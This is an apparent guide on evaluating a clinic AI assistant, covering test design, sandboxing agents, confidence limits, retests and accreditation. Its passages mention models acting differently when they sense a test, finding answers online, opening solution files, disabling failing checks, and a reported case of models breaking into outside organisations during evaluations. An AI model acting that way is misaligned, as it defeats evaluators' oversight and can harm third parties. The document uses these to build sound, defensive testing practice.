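Before anyone sees the assistant's answers, the manager writes down the main measure, the number of cases, the marking rules and the result that would count as a failure. NAAIMES calls this preregistration, and its definition also includes drafting the results report before the evaluators start work on the model.

Evaluators who adjust their prompts during testing need separate items for the final result. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. It describes mixing these groups as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. In the scam test, evaluators might reword 400 requests to find phrases that work, then report the success rate on 100 requests they had not used. The clinic test needs no tuning because nurses will get the product as it is. A few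 published cases are enough to check the hub's software.

The manager starts with about 20 cases to check that the program records every reply, then runs the full set several times. Answers can vary between runs even with the model's randomness set to zero, partly because of how the provider groups requests on its servers. Someone should also read the failed replies, because a total score won't show, for example, that the assistant misunderstood the format of 30 questions.

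Models sometimes behave differently when the wording suggests a test. Five hundred tidy, numbered cases arriving in an hour would clearly look like a test, both to the model and to the supplier's engineers. The hub can write the cases the way nurses type, spread them over several days, and send some from ordinary clinic accounts. If the clinic accounts get worse answers than the hub's own account, the supplier may be giving the hub special treatment.

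### Isolating AI agents

An assistant that only answers questions can do little damage during a test. If the supplier lets it order medicines and call ambulances, it becomes an AI agent, and a careless test could send a real ambulance to an invented patient. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported.

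NAAIMES recommends running the test in a sandbox (an isolated environment such as a virtual machine), with no internet access unless the test needs it. The hub would build a copy of the ordering system with invented stock and fake passwords, and allow the agent's machine to connect only to the model. Before the first run, a technician should try to open an outside website from that machine and confirm that the attempt fails. Some hosted models can search the web from the developer's servers, where the hub's firewall has no effect, so the hub must turn that feature off separately. One evaluator should watch the early runs and have the authority to stop them.

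Isolation also makes the score more reliable. NAAIMES warns that models may find the answers online, open solution files left in the test environment, or disable the checks they are failing. The hub should keep the answers on a different machine and search the logs for these shortcuts.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the hub asks the assistant 300 different questions about medicine doses and finds no harmful answer. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which so lucky a run would happen only 5% of the time:

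(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The assistant could therefore still give a harmful answer to about one question in 100, the same rate you get by dividing three by the number of cases.

The limit is higher if the assumptions fail. If the hub asks 60 questions five times each, the 300 answers may, in the worst case, amount to only 60 independent trials, which raises the limit to nearly 5%. If the markers notice only 80% of harmful answers, the limit for 300 independent trials is about 1.2%. If they notice every harmful answer and find one among the 300, it is about 1.6%. Each limit applies only to questions like those in the test and to the version tested.

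### The supplier's reply and the report

The hub sends the supplier a draft and gives it ten working days to reply. Suppose 250 of the Luganda cases describe a child with a danger sign, and the assistant refers 230 of them to hospital, or 92%. The supplier disputes ten of the 20 misses. Clinicians who didn't write the cases agree that Uganda's latest guidelines no longer require referral in four of them. Removing only those four would raise the score to 230 out of 246, or 93.5%, but the supplier has no reason to point out cases where an outdated answer worked in its favour. The clinicians should therefore check all 250 cases against the new guidelines before the hub corrects the score.

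The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for as much transparency as possible, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it. For the clinic assistant, the report would need to give the exact version, provider, settings, dates, state of the safeguards, number of cases and margin of error. It should also include the supplier's full reply. The hub would withhold the hidden cases and, in a misuse test, the prompts that worked. According to the UK AI Security Institute, evaluators still disagree about how far a single report template can suit different kinds of test. Purchasing officers will mostly want one page that answers the ministry's question, with the technical details attached.

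### Updates and retests

fathomai, in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, argues that evaluators have to keep pace with updates, because a system that passed last month may behave differently today. For the clinic assistant, a new model, new instructions, a changed filter or a revised drug list could each make the report out of date. The contract should require ten days' notice of any such change, and the report should state which parts of the product it covers.

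Repeating the full test after every update would be wasteful, so the hub could rerun only 60 cases that the assistant answered correctly in every earlier run. If an update breaks 5% of such answers, the check has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Marking 60 replies would cost about $600 per language at the prices in the hub's budget. The hub would repeat any failed case to rule out chance, and run the full test if the failure persists. Since some suppliers won't report their updates, the hub should also run the check every month.

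Repeated attempts make a test easier to pass. An assistant that gives harmful dose advice 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without a mistake. If the supplier can try four times, the chance of at least one clean run is about 18%, even if the supplier changes nothing between attempts. The hub should therefore ask the supplier to describe its fix before each retest, use new questions, and publish the number of attempts.

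### Advice, report or certificate

The same test can lead to three different outputs, and the ministry should choose before the hub plans the work.

| | Advice to a government | Public report | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Should this ministry buy the product, and on what conditions? | How did this version perform? | Does the product meet a fixed requirement? |
| Evidence | A small test may be enough, with professional judgement | A full test that others can check | A validated test with a pass mark |
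| What the hub needs | Confidentiality terms and knowledge of the ministry's clinics | The right to publish, and protection from lawsuits over its findings | Independence from buyers and sellers, repeat checks, and power to withdraw the certificate |
| Main weakness | Outsiders can't check it | Officials may not know how to apply it | Buyers may trust it after the product has changed |

Advice is the quickest to produce. If the ministry has only three weeks, the hub can run 50 cases, explain how uncertain the result is, and recommend a trial in ten clinics before a national purchase. A public report takes longer but also helps neighbouring ministries. A certificate is convenient for purchasing officers, who need only check that it is valid, but it makes the result depend heavily on the pass mark. If the requirement is 95%, products that score 94.9% and 95.1% get opposite results even though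 a 500-case test is too small to distinguish them.

The UAE lab already offers a certification mark, while the Eswatini centre is still exploring certification. A new hub would do better to start with advice and reports, because it can correct a report by issuing a new one, whereas buyers may already have awarded several contracts based on a mistaken certificate.

### Management standards and laboratory accreditation

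A supplier may answer a request for test results with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. That standard is for organisations that provide or use AI (ISO/IEC, 2023), so an auditor would typically check whether the supplier has an AI policy, has assigned responsibility for risks, and investigates complaints. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, so it sets no requirements for a certifier to check.

Suppose the supplier's managers set a target of referring 80% of children with danger signs. They measure, record and discuss the result every month, and the assistant reaches 82%. The company could have a well-run management system and still miss 18% of emergencies. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's research centre, makes the related criticism that existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the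 European law is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. JRC therefore wants standards that deal with the product itself. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system that the law requires, which is why the Commission asked for a new standard.

The certificate still has some value, because a supplier with a working management system is more likely to record its updates and to have someone to respond when a nurse reports a dangerous reply. The hub could ask for the certificate alongside the test, as evidence of good organisation.

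The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (ISO/IEC, 2025), an overview of testing AI systems, is a closer guide to the hub's own work. It covers test processes, data quality, model testing and documentation, and related parts cover red-teaming and systems that generate text from prompts. The hub would still have to write the Luganda cases and choose the pass mark itself.

Certifiers and testing laboratories also need different accreditations. BSI (2025), the British certification company, announced in November 2025 that the British accreditor UKAS had accredited it to certify management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, which concerns its competence to audit organisations. France's accreditor, Cofrac, uses ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certifiers of management systems and ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories, according to its *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*. The hub would need accreditation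 to ISO/IEC 17025.

To get accredited, the hub would choose an accreditation body and list the exact tests it wants covered. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, assessors then examine the laboratory's management system and its technical competence, including its staff, methods, equipment, the traceability of its measurements and the validity of its results. The hub might have to show them records of how well its Luganda markers agree, a written and validated test method, a list of software versions, and repeat results on an unchanged model.

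Traceability will be the hardest part to demonstrate. A laboratory that weighs medicines can trace its scales to a national standard for mass, but no such standard exists for a correct referral. The nearest substitute is a record of which clinicians agreed on each answer and which guidelines they used.

The standard applies to laboratories of any size, according to ANAB, an American accreditor. A hub with 20 staff could therefore apply for accreditation, perhaps for its Swahili test first, because that test will have the longest record of repeated use.
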